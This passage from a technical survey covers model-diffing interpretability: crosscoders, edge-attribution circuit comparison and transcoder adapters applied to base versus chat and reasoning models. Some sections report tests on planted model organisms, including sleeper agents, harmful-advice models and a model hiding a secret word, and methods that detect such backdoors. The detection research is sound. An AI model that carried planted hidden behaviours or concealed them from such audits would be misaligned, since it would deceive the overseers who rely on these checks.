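Minder and colleagues count a latent as chat-specific only if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The reconstruction limit is looser because even a new latent usually overlaps somewhat with others.

Suppose a latent's directions have lengths 0.1 in the base model and 1.0 in the chat model. Its score is ½ × (0.9/1.0 + 1) = 0.95, well inside the chat-only band. Suppose also that it fires on two tokens, with strengths 2 and 1, and the remaining activations along its chat direction are as follows.

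| | Token 1 (strength 2) | Token 2 (strength 1) | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.9 | 0.45 | (2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.45) / (2² + 1²) = 0.45 |
| Chat model | 1.8 | 0.9 | (2 × 1.8 + 1 × 0.9) / (2² + 1²) = 0.90 |

The error ratio is 0.45/0.90 = 0.5, so the latent fails the test. The base model contains half as much of the feature as the chat model, although based on the lengths we would have expected a tenth. Training seems to have strengthened this feature rather than created it.

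A latent can also pass both tests when the base model already used its direction in other contexts, because the calculation covers only the tokens on which the latent fires. If the base model used a direction to refuse questions about explosives, and the chat model now also uses it for questions about medication, a latent that fires only on medication questions would have ratios near zero. In their own L1 crosscoder (the version with the length penalty), Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only latents that pointed in almost the same direction. About 60% of the pairs fired mainly in different contexts. The researchers say that crosscoders can't distinguish a newly learned latent from an existing one that now activates in different contexts.

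### BatchTopK and the Gemma comparison

The proposed remedy was to stop penalising length. For each batch of n tokens, a BatchTopK crosscoder calculates fⱼ(‖dⱼᵇᵃˢᵉ‖ + ‖dⱼᶠᵗ‖) for every latent on every token, keeps the n × k largest values and sets the rest to zero. With k = 100, an average of 100 latents are active per token, although a complicated token can have more.

This removes the incentive for shrinkage, because keeping a short base direction now carries no penalty and reduces the error. It also discourages decoupling, because only a limited number of latents can be active on a token, and a shared latent uses one of those places while a base-only and chat-only pair uses two.

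Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, with 73,728 latents each and about 100 active per token. Sorting the latents by length gave very different results for the two kinds.

| Group | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |

Most of the 3,176 chat-only latents from the L1 crosscoder failed Latent Scaling, while most of the 134 from the newer BatchTopK crosscoder passed. To test whether the BatchTopK crosscoder had found fewer chat-specific latents overall, the researchers also took its 3,176 latents with the highest length scores, whether or not they fell in the chat-only band. This group contained more chat-specific latents than the L1 group at every threshold they tried. They saw the same pattern in two Llama models with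 1 and 8 billion weights. Many of the chat-only latents in Kissane and colleagues' independently trained crosscoder also showed signs of shrinkage.

Latent Scaling only tests representation, so they also tested whether the latents affected outputs. They added groups of latents to the base model's activations, fed the result into the chat model's remaining layers, and compared the predictions with those of the unmodified chat model. For the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the 3,176 latents with the highest length scores closed 50% of the gap between the base activations' predictions and the chat model's over the first nine tokens of a response, compared with 6% for the other half. For the L1 crosscoder, the half with the lower length scores did slightly better. Ranking the L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead identified the influential ones nearly as well as BatchTopK did, so an existing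 L1 crosscoder can still be useful.

Both crosscoders evidently missed a good deal of what makes the chat model behave differently. Using all their latents closed 59% of the gap over full responses, but transferring only the part of the chat activations that a crosscoder had failed to reconstruct closed slightly more.

### What the new latents responded to

The BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents were often specific. One fires on "What is the current Gold price?" but not on "What determines the current Gold price?", apparently because answering the first question requires information that the model can't look up. Others respond to false statements by the user or to the requested length of an answer. Several concern refusal, including one that fires when someone asks how to build a bomb but not on a hostile remark about French people, and another that does the reverse.

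Steering with these two refusal latents changed the model's answer to "How do I make cheese?" in different ways. With the bomb latent, the model first declined, saying that cheese-making is complex and requires safety precautions. With the other, it first warned about harmful stereotypes. In both cases it then discussed making cheese, so neither latent controls the whole process of refusing.

About 40% of the chat-only latents fired mainly on template tokens, the markers that show where each turn of a conversation begins and ends. Using the chat model's activations on those tokens and the base model's everywhere else brought the predictions at least as close to the chat model's as adding the more chat-specific half of the latents did. Removing the markers from the data may therefore discard much of what training changed. But keeping them makes the comparison less fair, because little in the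 base model's training would have taught it what they mean. Kissane and colleagues avoided Gemma's official template because it often broke the base model, and Minder and colleagues suggest that this is one reason the earlier work found so few chat latents.

### Why crosscoders miss small changes

Even with BatchTopK, a crosscoder is biased towards shared features. A latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces the total error by 1.2, so training favors it over one that reduces the error by 1.0 in the fine-tuned model only. Minder and colleagues tried letting each model choose its own active latents. This produced more chat-only latents, but it also increased decoupling and yielded no more genuinely chat-specific ones.

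Rarity makes the bias much worse. Suppose the shared latent fires on 1 token in 100 and the new one on 1 in 10,000. Their average benefits per token are then 0.012 and 0.0001, a ratio of 120 to 1. If the dictionary is too small for everything the models represent, leaving out the new feature loses little average benefit.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues demonstrated this competition with artificial activations whose true features they knew. Exclusive latents fired about as often as shared ones when there were 450 true features and 4,096 latents, but more often when there were 700 true features and only 1,024 latents. This is probably because an exclusive latent has to cover several unrelated things to be worth including, which would also explain the muddled ones that Anthropic had found in real models. In those models, exclusive features fired about ten times as often as shared ones.

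The team reduced the competition by reserving about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for shared features. These latents had the same direction in both models and a sparsity penalty 10 to 20% as large as the other latents had, so they could represent what the models had in common at a lower penalty. Most of the remaining exclusive features then had a single recognisable meaning. When the team compared a sleeper agent with an ordinary helpful model, about 90% of the exclusive features related to the planted behaviour.

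Narrow fine-tuning is a difficult case because it may barely change the activations while having a large effect on behaviour. Suppose both models' activations at a token have length 100, and fine-tuning has added a perpendicular component of length 1. The crosscoder has to reproduce squared lengths totalling about 20,000, of which the new component contributes only 1. Subtracting one activation from the other, however, leaves only the new component.

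### Training on the difference

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add this difference to the training objective. Their additional loss is

‖(hᶠᵗ − hᵇᵃˢᵉ) − Σ fⱼ(dⱼᶠᵗ − dⱼᵇᵃˢᵉ)‖²

where the sum covers only the latents that they have not reserved for shared features. They reserve 20% of the dictionary for shared features and allow more of those to be active at once. Because the reserved latents can't help with the difference, the other 80% have to account for it. The new loss has a weight of only 0.005, since larger weights made the crosscoder worse at rebuilding the activations.

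They also choose text that is likely to make the models differ. They take 200,000 general prompts, have the base model answer half and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, and run every answer through both models. These answers make up about a tenth of the training tokens, and most of the rest come from ordinary web text and chat.

The test used ten model organisms. Six gave harmful advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports, two had learned false facts, one concealed the word "gold", and one had learned a preference for cats. For each organism, the researchers examined the three non-shared latents with the most extreme length scores. They counted a success if both steering with a latent and reading the passages that most activated it pointed to the trained behaviour.

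Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' version with reserved shared features on six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders on four, or possibly five at one setting where the paper is inconsistent. The comparison is encouraging, but the researchers knew what they were looking for when they judged the latents. They also included the fine-tuning data in the crosscoder's training by default. They tried leaving it out for two kinds of organism, and this made little difference to which latents they recovered. But for one of them, the false-facts model about an abortion vote in Kansas, steering away from the latent also produced the false claims.

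The latents were useful in different ways. With the false baking advice, steering made the base model agree that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, a claim it had correctly denied before. With the hidden word, steering produced riddles and caution but never "gold". The word appeared only in the passages that activated the latent most. With the cat-loving model, steering had weak effects until the researchers asked the model about its favourite animal.

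In most of the organisms, only the highest-ranked latent had any systematic effect, so some of the top three are likely to be false leads. The paper reports a false-positive rate of zero, but this is really a miss rate, because it counts the organisms on which a method found nothing useful.

Kassem and colleagues' length scores also need a different interpretation, because they divide the length of one of a latent's two directions by the sum of both lengths. Lengths of 0.1 and 1.0 would therefore score about 0.91. In one of their runs, the most extreme latent scored only 0.525, so one direction was about 10% longer than the other. This latent would count as shared on Minder and colleagues' scale. It stood out only because nearly all the others were even closer to 0.5. The two directions of a typical latent in that run were also far from parallel, which the length score does not measure.

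The control was a comparison of two identical copies of a Llama model, which gave scores between 0.492 and 0.506. That rules out one kind of false alarm, but identical copies have the same activations on the same text. Comparing two harmless fine-tuning runs would be a better test of whether a score of 0.525 is unusual.

### Whether a simpler method would do

Kassem and colleagues also compared their Delta-Crosscoder with the much simpler Activation Difference Lens, using the 1-to-5 grading scale from the lens's own tests. The two methods scored about the same on harmful advice and false facts, and both got full marks on the hidden word. The lens did better on the cat-loving model.

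Kassem and colleagues attribute the lens's advantage partly to the agent that used it, which could question the models, while their grader was given only fixed examples. But in the lens's own tests, an agent that could not ask questions did nearly as well. It makes sense to try the lens first when finding out what subject a model was trained on, because Delta-Crosscoder needs about 200 million tokens of training. A crosscoder is more useful afterwards, when the investigator wants separate features to examine. In the harmful-advice models, for instance, the crosscoder found one latent that increased the bad advice and another that controlled refusal.

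Another option is to train an ordinary SAE on only the difference hᶠᵗ − hᵇᵃˢᵉ. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares this design, called a Diff-SAE, with a crosscoder. The Diff-SAE's input is half as long as the crosscoder's, and its features don't have to compete with features the two models share. But subtraction discards a feature's starting value, so a Diff-SAE alone can't tell a new feature from a strengthened one. For example, a feature that goes from 0 to 1 and one that goes from 5 to 6 both give a difference of 1.

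### An applied case: the SimPO study

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025) used a crosscoder to investigate whether further training with SimPO had improved the abilities of the chat model Gemma-2-9b-it or mainly its presentation. SimPO is a method that learns from preferred and rejected answers. It had raised the model's rating on LMArena, a site where people vote between models' answers, by 20 points overall, or 15 after adjusting for style. In mathematics, the adjustment turned a gain of 10 points into a loss of 12.

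The study first compared the models from before and after SimPO directly, using a BatchTopK crosscoder with 114,688 latents, and found no latents unique to either model. It then compared each model with the pre-trained base model in a separate crosscoder and used Latent Scaling to select the unique latents, which gave 113 for the original chat model and 92 for the SimPO model. Claude 3 Opus described these latents from the passages that activated them and sorted them into 30 categories. The study reports large changes in the share of latents in each category, but the shares correspond to very small counts.

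| Category | Original chat model | SimPO model | Reported change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and moderation | 18 of 112 | 19 of 89 | +32.8% |
| Language abilities | 7 of 112 | 8 of 89 | +43.8% |
| Instruction following | 2 of 112 | 4 of 89 | +151.7% |
| Hallucination detection | 4 of 112 | 1 of 89 | −68.5% |

The 32.8% rise in safety features comes from one extra latent on a shorter list. Retraining either crosscoder with a new seed could easily change the counts by that much. The number of latents also depends on dictionary size. When Kassem and colleagues enlarged their dictionary from an expansion factor of 5 to 32, about six latents covered behaviour that one or two had covered before. Four latents for following instructions may therefore represent no more ability than two. Boughorbel and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis can't establish that these differences caused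 the differences in performance.

The direct comparison was the right one for isolating SimPO's effect, and its empty result is more informative than the percentages. The researchers suggest that SimPO adjusted existing preferences without creating new representations. That is plausible, but the crosscoder may have missed new representations, since an ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder also missed the known change in at least half of Kassem and colleagues' model organisms. Running a Delta-Crosscoder on the two models, and on a copy with a planted change of similar size, would help show which explanation is right.

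### From new features to a pathway

Most of these crosscoders read one layer of each model, so the new features they find do not by themselves show a pathway. A new latent at layer 13 can show what information has appeared there, but not which heads or neurons put it there or which later components use it. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues similarly note that exclusive features can match the expected behaviour without reflecting a real difference in how the two models process information.

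In the three-unit network from the beginning, a crosscoder that read only C would find the same change whether training had altered the connection from B or what A responds to. To distinguish these cases, the investigator has to trace the feature back to the components that feed it and compare the connections between them before and after training.

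## Tracing the connections that training changed

Researchers can trace changed connections by finding the circuit for a behaviour in the model before and after training, then comparing the two sets of edges. They can also train a small network that imitates only what changed, then trace the connections among its features.

### Scoring every edge at once

Path patching tests one edge at a time. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, say that testing a whole network this way takes two runs of the model per edge per prompt. With 30,000 edges and 1,000 prompts, that is 60 million runs, which the investigator then has to repeat on the other model.

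Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all these effects together. It needs pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The keys on the cabinet" (the clean prompt) and "The key on the cabinet" (the corrupted one), which call for different verbs. The investigator chooses an output score L, perhaps the logit for "are" minus the logit for "is", runs the model on both prompts, and records what each edge carries. A backward pass, the calculation that training uses to obtain gradients, then gives the sensitivity of L to a small change in each edge. The edge's score is

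|(e_corr − e_clean)ᵀ ∇L|

where e_clean and e_corr are the activations that the edge carries on the two prompts. An edge scores highly only if its activation differs between the prompts and the output is sensitive to that difference.

A gradient describes small changes, though, and the difference between two prompts may be large. Suppose the output depends on an edge through ReLU(e − 1), with e = 0 on the clean prompt and e = 2 on the corrupted one. Patching the edge would change the output by 1, but the gradient at e = 0 is zero, so the edge's EAP score is also zero.

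Michael Hanna and colleagues dealt with this in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) by adding integrated gradients, which average the gradient over m points on the way from one prompt to the other. The method is known as EAP-IG, and its score is

|(e_corr − e_clean)ᵀ (1/m) Σ ∇L(eₖ)|, for k = 1 to m

With m = 5, the points in the example are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradients at these points are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, which average 0.6, so the score is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. This is close to the true effect of 1, but it takes five backward passes instead of one.

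Most versions of EAP-IG move the model's input embeddings from one prompt to the other in equal steps. An edge's activation may change mostly in a single step, but the formula weights every step equally. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) instead weights each gradient by how much the activation changed in that step. When the search was repeated on fresh samples of prompts, the resulting circuits agreed with one another at least as well as those from EAP-IG, and often better.

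### Turning scores into a circuit

The investigator averages each edge's score over many prompt pairs, ranks the edges, keeps the top ones and discards any that no longer connect to the rest. The investigator then usually checks the circuit's faithfulness by comparing its behaviour with the full model's while holding every edge outside the circuit at its corrupted value.

How many edges to keep is a matter of judgement. Hanna and colleagues got over 85% faithfulness from 1–2% of edges on fairly simple tasks. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) reports results for three cut-offs: the top 2.5% of edges, the top 5%, and the smallest set with a faithfulness above 0.85. Using several cut-offs is a sensible precaution because a cut-off can make a small change in scores look like a large one, as it can with the counts of heads during training. If the circuit has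 a fixed size, each edge that enters also pushes another out, even if the score of the edge pushed out has not changed.

Another method is to compare the scores directly, without extracting a circuit. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) does this for models before and after reinforcement learning.

### Arithmetic before and after fine-tuning

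Earlier comparisons of this kind had mostly used tasks that the base model could already do. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used five that Pythia-1.4B mostly failed: addition and subtraction, multiplication and division, continuing a number sequence, finding least common multiples, and evaluating linear functions. Fine-tuning with rank-32 LoRA adapters raised accuracy from 16–40% to 80–99%. These ranges use the version of the addition and subtraction task with numbers up to 300.

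The researchers ran EAP-IG on the base model and ten later checkpoints, using problems they had kept out of the training data, and kept 5% of the edges each time. To measure how much the circuit changed, they used

Δ = (1/n) Σ (Δsₜ / S₀) × 100%

where n is the number of steps between checkpoints, Δsₜ is the number of edges that changed in step t, and S₀ is the number in the initial circuit. They calculated the same rate for nodes. Suppose a circuit starts with 1,000 edges and 100 nodes. If 200 edges change in the first step and 100 in the second, the edge rate is (20% + 10%) / 2 = 15%. If 6 nodes change and then 4, the node rate is (6% + 4%) / 2 = 5%.

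In the experiments, edges changed two to three times as fast as nodes. The edges that appeared or disappeared were mostly in the middle layers, the added nodes were in the middle and later layers, and the early layers hardly changed. As accuracy improved, fewer changes occurred between checkpoints. Edges also changed faster than nodes with full fine-tuning, with two other methods that train few weights, and in two larger models, GPT-Neo 2.7B and OPT-6.7B. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning builds new circuits mainly by reconnecting components, whereas earlier studies had found small additions to existing circuits.

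The ratio of two or three is weaker evidence for this than it looks. A node stays in the circuit as long as any of its edges does, so nine of its ten edges could be replaced and the node would still count as unchanged. Edges would probably change faster than nodes even if the scores were only fluctuating at random. The rate also adds up changes that may cancel out. In the worked example, 300 edge changes could leave the final circuit differing from the first by anywhere from 100 to 300 edges, with 100 being the case where the second step undid half of the first.

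An experiment in the same paper gives better support. The researchers found the five layers with the most edge changes and retrained the model with a LoRA rank of 32 in those layers and 8 elsewhere. On addition and subtraction up to 300, this reached 82.7% accuracy, compared with 77.5% when they chose the five layers at random. On sequences the figures were 92.2% and 81.7%, and on the other three tasks the advantage was between 0.5 and 2.2 percentage points. All are averages over five seeds. The edge comparison therefore seems to identify layers where a higher rank helps, although this doesn't show that the individual edges are right. The method also requires fine-tuning the model once beforehand to find the layers.

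### A new edge in the circuit may be an old connection

An edge's score depends on the activation it carries and on everything between it and the output. Training can therefore bring an edge into the circuit without changing the edge's own weights.

In the three-unit network from the beginning, C = ReLU(A + wB), where A detects property p and B detects property q. Let the clean input have q but not p, let the corrupted input have neither, and let C be the output score. The four edges then have these EAP scores.

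| Edge | Base model | Training changes w | Training changes A |
|---|---|---|---|
| q to A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| q to B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A to C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B to C | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The edge scores distinguish the two fine-tuned models even though their outputs are identical. But in each model, two edges join the circuit, and training changed only one of them. In the first model, B already detected q, and the edge from q to B became important only because B now affects C. In the second, the edge from A to C is unchanged but joined the circuit because A now carries something new.

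Comparing the two circuits gives the investigator a route to examine, but they still have to find the altered link within it. In a real network, they can put the base model's weights back into one component at a time and see when the route stops working. A layer whose activations changed a great deal doesn't necessarily contain the important edges. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) measures activation change and causal importance separately, in four models and on six datasets.

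### Faithful circuits in a model that fails

Before fine-tuning, Pythia-1.4B got most of the arithmetic wrong. But the circuits Wang and colleagues found in it had a faithfulness above 80% on most tasks, and 77.52% on addition and subtraction.

This is possible because faithfulness compares the circuit with the full model, not with the right answer. Wang and colleagues define it as

1 − |F(M) − F(C)| / F(M)

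where F(M) is the full model's performance and F(C) the circuit's. If the model scores 0.20 and its circuit scores 0.16, faithfulness is 80%, the same as for a model that scores 0.95 with a circuit at 0.76.

It is therefore unclear what the base model's circuit computes. It may detect that a number comes next and guess one of about the right size. After fine-tuning, the circuit presumably does some calculation. The edges that differ between the two circuits could be a new route for calculating, the remains of an old route for guessing, or a mix of the two. An edge in both circuits may have had nothing to do with arithmetic in the base model.

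Wang and colleagues did show that the base model's circuits were not arbitrary. They altered between 10% and 90% of the problems, for example by changing 7 + 12 to 7 + 15, and repeated the search. The circuits changed much less in the base and fine-tuned models than in a network with random weights. The base model therefore probably processes these prompts in some consistent way, but a model that guessed in a consistent way would pass the same test. Meloux and colleagues, in their paper on dead salmon effects, suggest using randomised networks to check faithfulness too, by running the entire search on them and seeing how high the scores get.

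It would also be fairer to start with a circuit found using only problems that the base model can solve. Before any fine-tuning, Pythia-1.4B got 46.9% of additions and subtractions right for numbers up to 100, although it may have got some of them right by luck.

### How much circuits vary within one model

Circuit searches can find quite different circuits even when the model hasn't changed. Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new samples from the same set of prompts and ran the circuit search on each. Across three models and three tasks, the overlap between circuits (edges in both divided by edges in either) averaged 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 72% of their edges, so if one had come from a fine-tuned model, a researcher might have wrongly concluded that training had replaced more than a quarter of the circuit.

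Some of this variation is real. When the researchers measured effects exactly in GPT-2 small, without gradients, an edge's effect typically varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average size. EAP's approximation made the variation larger than the average. The researchers tentatively suggest an overlap of 0.8 over at least 100 samples as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Their figure of 0.561 shouldn't be applied to other studies, because some of their circuits had only 3 to 33 edges, and changing a few edges makes a large difference in a circuit that small. Anyone comparing two models can still make the same calculation for each one and count only the difference between the models that exceeds the variation within each.

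The wording of the prompts can matter even more. When Wu and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement, the sentence templates fell into two groups, and the circuits for one group shared almost no edges with those for the other. This complicates comparisons of base and chat models, which people normally prompt in different formats. It is safest to give both models identical text and compare them one template at a time.

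### Similar edges, different function

Even a reliable count of shared edges doesn't show whether two circuits do the same job. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, tested this with anchoring, the tendency for an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. Their prompts opened with a low or high number in a sentence about a slot machine, then asked an unrelated factual question with nine possible answers. The control prompts had a string of X's in place of the number. They scored the output as the logit for the right answer minus the logit for the answer that matched the irrelevant number.

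Within one model, the top 5% of edges for low numbers and the top 5% for high numbers had 66–71% of their edges in common. A base model and its instruction-tuned version shared almost as many, at 64–66%. Swapping the low-number and high-number circuits within a model made little difference. But when circuits were tested in Qwen2.5-7B on low numbers, the model's own circuit recovered 0.917 of the anchoring effect, while the one from its instruction-tuned version recovered only 0.291.

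The edges that the two circuits did not share evidently mattered a lot. Transfer was often much better for high numbers, so instruction tuning had not replaced the whole pathway. The cut-off may also have been too strict for some models, since the instruction-tuned Llama's own circuit recovered only 0.408 of the effect on low numbers. Larger circuits transferred better. An investigator should try each circuit in the other model before concluding that the two are the same or different.

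### Modelling the change itself

Circuits like these consist of whole heads and MLP layers, so a new edge between two of them shows little about what information passes along it. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) get finer detail by modelling only the difference between two models.

A transcoder is a sparse network that learns to imitate an MLP layer. It takes the layer's input, computes a few active features, and tries to produce the layer's output, whereas an SAE rebuilds its own input. Replacing a whole MLP layer this way is hard, because the transcoder has to reproduce everything the layer does. A transcoder adapter leaves the base model's MLP in place and learns only what training added:

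MLPᵇᵃˢᵉ(x) + T(x) ≈ MLPᶠᵗ(x)

where T(x) = D·ReLU(Ex + b) + c. Each row of E determines what one feature responds to, and the matching column of D determines what that feature adds to the residual stream.

To train the adapters, the researchers build a replacement model from the fine-tuned model. At every layer, they replace the MLP with the base model's MLP and add an adapter beside it. They leave the rest of the fine-tuned model, including the attention layers, unchanged. They then train only the adapters, with four aims.

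The replacement model's predictions should match those of the fine-tuned model. Its residual stream should match at every layer. Few features should be active at a time. Finally, the layers of the two models should be interchangeable, which is the purpose of the bridging loss. The researchers take the replacement model's residual stream ĥ after layer ℓ, pass it through the remaining layers of the fine-tuned model, and compare the result with the fine-tuned model's ordinary predictions y. They also do the reverse, starting from the fine-tuned model's stream h:

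KL(y, Mᶠᵗ(ĥ)) + KL(y, Mʳᵉᵖ(h))

Here Mᶠᵗ and Mʳᵉᵖ stand for the remaining layers of each model, and KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The full loss covers every layer, but the researchers pick one layer at random for each training step to reduce computation.

The bridging loss is needed because a small error in the residual stream can have a large effect if it lies along a direction that later layers use. When Hu and colleagues left this loss out, the activations still matched closely, but predictions got worse when they combined layers from the two models, most of all when they replaced the final layers.

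Matching the residual stream also helps to put each change in the right place. Suppose training has changed w in the three-unit network. A and B are always 0 or 1, so the difference ReLU(A + B) − ReLU(A) is B, and an adapter at C needs one feature that reads B and writes to C. If training has changed A instead, the adapter needs a feature at A that reads q. Either adapter would reproduce C in either model, so A must match as well to rule out the wrong adapter.

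### A maths model and its reasoning version

Hu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek made from it by distillation, using 800,000 training examples from a larger model that reasons at length before answering. The adapters had 8,192 features in each of 28 layers, about 229,000 in all, and were trained on 50,000 reasoning transcripts from a different model, QwQ-32B.

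The researchers then measured how often each model's most likely next token differed from the reasoning model's.

| Model | Different top token |
|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2% |
| Hybrid (reasoning model with the base MLPs) | 28.5% |
| With the sparsest adapters | 13.6% |
| With the densest adapters | 9.2% |
| Hybrid with its MLPs fine-tuned directly | 8.5% |

The last row estimates the best result possible from changing the MLPs with this training data. The densest adapters closed about 96% of the gap between the hybrid and that limit, with an average of 10 features active per layer on each token. The sparsest averaged 0.1, so most layers had no active features on a given token. Ordinary transcoders and SAEs typically need 20 to 200 active features per token.

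On mathematics and science tests, the replacement models wrote answers as long as the reasoning model's and typically recovered 50–90% of its gain in accuracy, but they were less stable. With the adapters that Hu and colleagues used for most of their analysis, which averaged 1.4 active features, 8.3% of answers broke down into repetition, compared with 0.2% for the reasoning model.

GPT-5-mini sorted a sample of 7,000 features by the passages that activated them and the tokens they promoted. It classed 48% as general language and 37% as technical content in mathematics, science or code. Only 8.6% reflected behaviors typical of reasoning models, such as checking work or expressing doubt. Hu and colleagues suggest that more of the training's effect came from greater knowledge of technical subjects than from new reasoning mechanisms.

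The count is weak evidence for that, as the researchers partly acknowledge. The passages all came from transcripts about mathematics, code and science, where technical features can fire often. A count also weights every feature equally, but their own study of hesitation shows that a small share of the features can have a very large effect.

### Attribution graphs and the word "wait"

An attribution graph traces how features influence one another, and finally the output, on a single prompt. Researchers at Anthropic introduced the method in *Circuit Tracing*, using transcoders in place of the MLPs. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes the procedure, the investigator first adds an error term for whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce. They then hold the attention patterns and the scaling factors in the normalisation layers at the values they had on that prompt. With these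 fixed, the influence of one feature on another is a simple product,

aₛ × (dₛᵀ J eₜ)

where aₛ is the strength of the source feature, dₛ is the direction it writes, eₜ is the direction the target feature reads, and J describes how the fixed parts of the network carry a signal from one to the other. If the source has a strength of 3 and the term in brackets is 0.5, the source contributes 1.5 to the target's input. The investigator calculates these contributions backwards from the output and removes the weak ones to leave a readable graph.

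Hu and colleagues adapted this to show only the computation that training changed. The nodes in their graphs are the input tokens, the adapter features and the possible next tokens. The base model's MLPs are part of the paths between nodes, so an edge from one adapter feature to another may pass through several layers of the base model's original computation.

They used these graphs to study why reasoning models so often write "wait" and start checking their work. In one example, after the model had worked on a competition problem for about 1,100 tokens and correctly concluded that the answer was 70, its most likely next token was "Wait".

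Most of the contribution came from features that directly promote words of hesitation. These features received little input from other adapter features, except some that fire only on formatting tokens in the prompt. The rest of their input came from the prompt and the text so far, through the base model's own computation. This is relevant to the dispute over whether reasoning training reuses what a model already had. Surprisingly, the "70" itself did not contribute meaningfully, and there was no sign of a new feature that checked the answer or represented doubt. Graphs for other uses of "wait" were similar, including one where a typo in the prompt seemed to have confused the model.

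To test this account, the researchers selected every feature with "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively" among the ten tokens it promoted most, and every feature that fired mainly on one of the formatting tokens. This gave 4,812 hesitation features and 811 formatting features, about 2.4% of the total.

| Model | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| All adapter features | 5.5 |
| Without the hesitation features | 1.5 |
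| Without either group | 0.5 |
| Hybrid plus formatting features only | 0.2 |
| Hybrid plus hesitation features only | 1.5 |
| Hybrid plus both groups | 8.2 |

As the researchers point out, removing features that promote "wait" was bound to make the word rarer. The last three rows are more informative. The two groups together had a far larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, as one would expect if the formatting features feed into the hesitation features. Adding or removing 50,000 random features had less effect than changing these 5,623.

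Removing both groups cut the length of answers by more than half. On AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, the average fell from 7,200 tokens to 3,200. Accuracy did not fall on AMC23, MATH500 or the science test GPQA Diamond, but on AIME25, the hardest test, it fell from 26% to 20%. Each model attempted AIME25's 30 problems ten times, so the drop is about 18 correct answers out of 300. Much of the hesitation apparently made answers longer without improving them, though some of it may help on hard problems.

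The researchers also tried to suppress the features in the real reasoning model by adding an adapter that wrote the opposite of each one. At full strength, this made the output incoherent. At half strength, it shortened the answers and lowered accuracy slightly. These effects are reasonable evidence that the features correspond to something in the model, but there are 5,623 of them, far too many to form a pathway that a person could check by hand.

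### What adapters leave out

The replacement model takes its attention layers from the fine-tuned model, so an adapter can't explain anything that training changed in those layers. If a head has learned to attend to an earlier step in the working, the adapter features receive the information that the head brings. The graphs also can't show why a head attended to one token and not another, because attention patterns are held fixed.

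The hybrid model is a partial check on this. It has all the trained attention layers, yet its answers averaged about 1,200 tokens over the four tests and showed few signs of extended reasoning. Adding example answers to the prompt did not bring the behaviour back, and neither did retuning the normalisation layers. Hu and colleagues conclude that changes outside the MLPs are not enough to produce it. But about 32% of the hybrid's answers broke down into repetition, so some of its failure may come from combining parts that had not been trained together. The behaviour may also need the attention changes as well as the MLP changes. Testing the opposite hybrid, with the base model's attention and the trained MLPs, would help to settle that.

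Edge scores cover attention as well as MLPs, so the two approaches are useful together. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), for example, applies EAP-IG to attention heads that emerge when models are trained to reason.

An adapter graph also leaves out the details of the old computation that the new features rely on. To see both the old computation and the new features, an investigator can trace a full attribution graph in each model with the same set of transcoders. But those transcoders were trained on one of the models and may fit the other less well. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) controls for this when tracing the effect of editing a single fact in Gemma 2 2B. It uses two sets of transcoders, the original and a copy fine-tuned on the edited model, and traces the same prompt with each set in each model. If a feature appears in the unedited model after switching to the fine-tuned transcoders, it comes from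 the transcoders and not the edit.

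## Testing whether a traced pathway produces the behaviour

Circuit tracing produces a list of components and connections that probably matter. Most such lists are ranked using gradients, which only approximate the effect of an intervention, so the investigator still has to intervene on the pathway and measure the effect. Five properties are worth testing.

| Property | Intervention | Result if the pathway is right |
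|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Ablate the pathway | The behaviour fails |
| Sufficiency | Ablate everything else | The behaviour survives |
| Completeness | Remove the same part from the full model and from the isolated circuit | Both respond alike |
| Specificity | Ablate the pathway and run other tasks | The other tasks survive |
| Stability | Repeat the tests on new kinds of prompt | The results hold |

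### Necessity, and heads that only look right

Many of these tests were developed on one small task: completing sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to" with the name that appears only once. The usual score is the logit for the right name minus the logit for the wrong one. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this behaviour in GPT-2 small to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some detect that "Tom" has appeared twice, others stop later heads from attending to "Tom", and three "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output. The circuit did well on most of the paper's tests but failed the hardest ones.

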